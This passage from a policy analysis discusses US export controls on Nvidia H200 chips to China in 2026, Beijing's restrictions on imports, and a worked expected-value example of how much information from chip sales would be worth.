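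It is also unclear what Washington would ask for. Daugherty, Brookings and ITIF name no Chinese policy that the threat of a cut-off has changed or might change. A cut-off could slow Chinese AI even without winning a concession, but the United States can slow it sooner by not selling in the first place.

China also has leverage over the United States. Bresnick thinks the Trump administration softened its technology policy because Beijing's export controls on rare earths had alarmed it. In November 2026 China extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing was keeping its retaliation options open while it waited to see how Washington enforced new chip rules. An American president who threatened to stop chip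 sales would have to consider losing those minerals.

Restricting sales can also provide some leverage, because Washington can offer to lift the restrictions. The decision to allow H200 sales followed trade negotiations with China. But Beijing valued the offer less than American officials might have expected.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

In January 2026 the United States began considering H200 exports case by case. Nvidia had to bring eligible chips from Taiwan into the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff before sending them to China. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

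According to CSIS, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planned to cap imports of advanced ones. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing let in some Nvidia H200 chips over the summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

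*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives the clearest picture of what Beijing wanted. It cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might cover fewer than 200,000 chips. For *inference* (running a finished model), companies were to prioritize Chinese chips.

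This division makes sense for a government that wants to replace Nvidia. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so a limited supply of H200s helps the labs keep up with American ones. Inference gives Huawei and its Chinese competitors a large market where their chips are good enough.

Beijing also set wider rules for buying Chinese technology:

- Data-centre operators should get more than half their chips from Chinese producers.
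- Chip factories should get half their tools from Chinese manufacturers.
- Telecoms operators must remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, under an instruction from 2024.

Chinese companies would buy much more from Nvidia if they could. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and allowed under American rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

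Those orders are the best evidence the advocates of selling have, because they show that Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia after four years of controls. But Beijing decides how many of the chips those companies can have. In October 2025, Smith and Burack predicted that it would shut out only the American chips it could replace and keep buying the rest. Beijing has been stricter, holding back most of the H200s even though no Chinese chip matches them. More American approvals would not make China much more dependent while Beijing keeps this policy.

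### The position in December 2026

Nvidia has now stopped the sales as well. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s or other chips of that generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By early December Congress was also preparing to ban sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips.

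Outsiders have conflicting numbers even for these licensed sales, which should be the easiest to count. Nvidia has earned about $25,000 for each H100 or H200 it sold outside China. At that price, the $2.4 billion it reported for the quarter would pay for about 96,000 chips, while the 600,000 chips said to be in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion. Some may have arrived after the quarter ended or come through other sellers, but Kessler's statement makes it unlikely that many were there before mid-July. The Commerce Department may know from its licence records how many chips were sold, but the public does not.

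Washington is also tightening the rules on chips outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule requiring licences for certain chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that the rule also covers some overseas data centres that rent substantial computing capacity to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry strongly objected.

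Renting out chips, like other services, would preserve more access and leverage than selling them, because the data centre's operator knows which company is using them and can end the service at once. If the new licences require that information, Washington will learn more about those customers than it would from an H200 shipped to Beijing. Anyone who values dependence mainly for intelligence or leverage should therefore prefer licensed renting to sales. But renting still gives Chinese labs more compute, which they could use to train models that later run on Chinese chips.

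### What is a warning worth?

Information from sales is valuable only if it would change what the United States does. An invented example shows how to compare that value with the harm from selling.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is running a dangerous hidden AI programme. If the United States did nothing, the programme would cause it a loss of 100 units. A response would prevent all of that harm but cause a loss of 30 units.

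Without any information, the United States has two choices:

- Doing nothing costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average.
- Responding just in case always costs 30.

It should do nothing and accept an average cost of 20.

Now suppose that records from chip sales would reveal the programme in 80 percent of the cases where it exists, and would never give a false alarm. The United States responds only if it gets a warning:

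- The programme exists and the records reveal it: 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8
- The programme exists and the records miss it: 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4
- There is no programme: 0

The information lowers the average loss from 20 to 8.8, so it is worth 11.2. Selling chips to get it makes sense only if the sales do less than 11.2 of extra harm.

That calculation assumes that the United States has no other way to find the programme. Suppose instead that satellites, spies and Chinese publications would reveal it 60 percent of the time without any sales:

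0.2 × 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 3.6 + 8 = 11.6

If sales records raise the detection rate from 60 to 80 percent, they reduce the cost from 11.6 to 8.8. The records are then worth 2.8, a quarter of the earlier figure.

The chips could easily do that much harm, because they might help the rival build the programme. If selling them raised the chance of a hidden programme from 20 to 27 percent, the average cost with the better information would be:

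0.27 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) = about 11.9

That is slightly worse than the 11.6 it would face if it sold nothing and relied on its other sources.

Nobody knows the real probabilities or costs, but supplier records would probably add less than 20 percentage points to the detection rate. A government hiding a programme from Washington would have good reason to use chips that were made by Huawei, smuggled or bought through a reseller, and to keep the programme's name off any American export licence.
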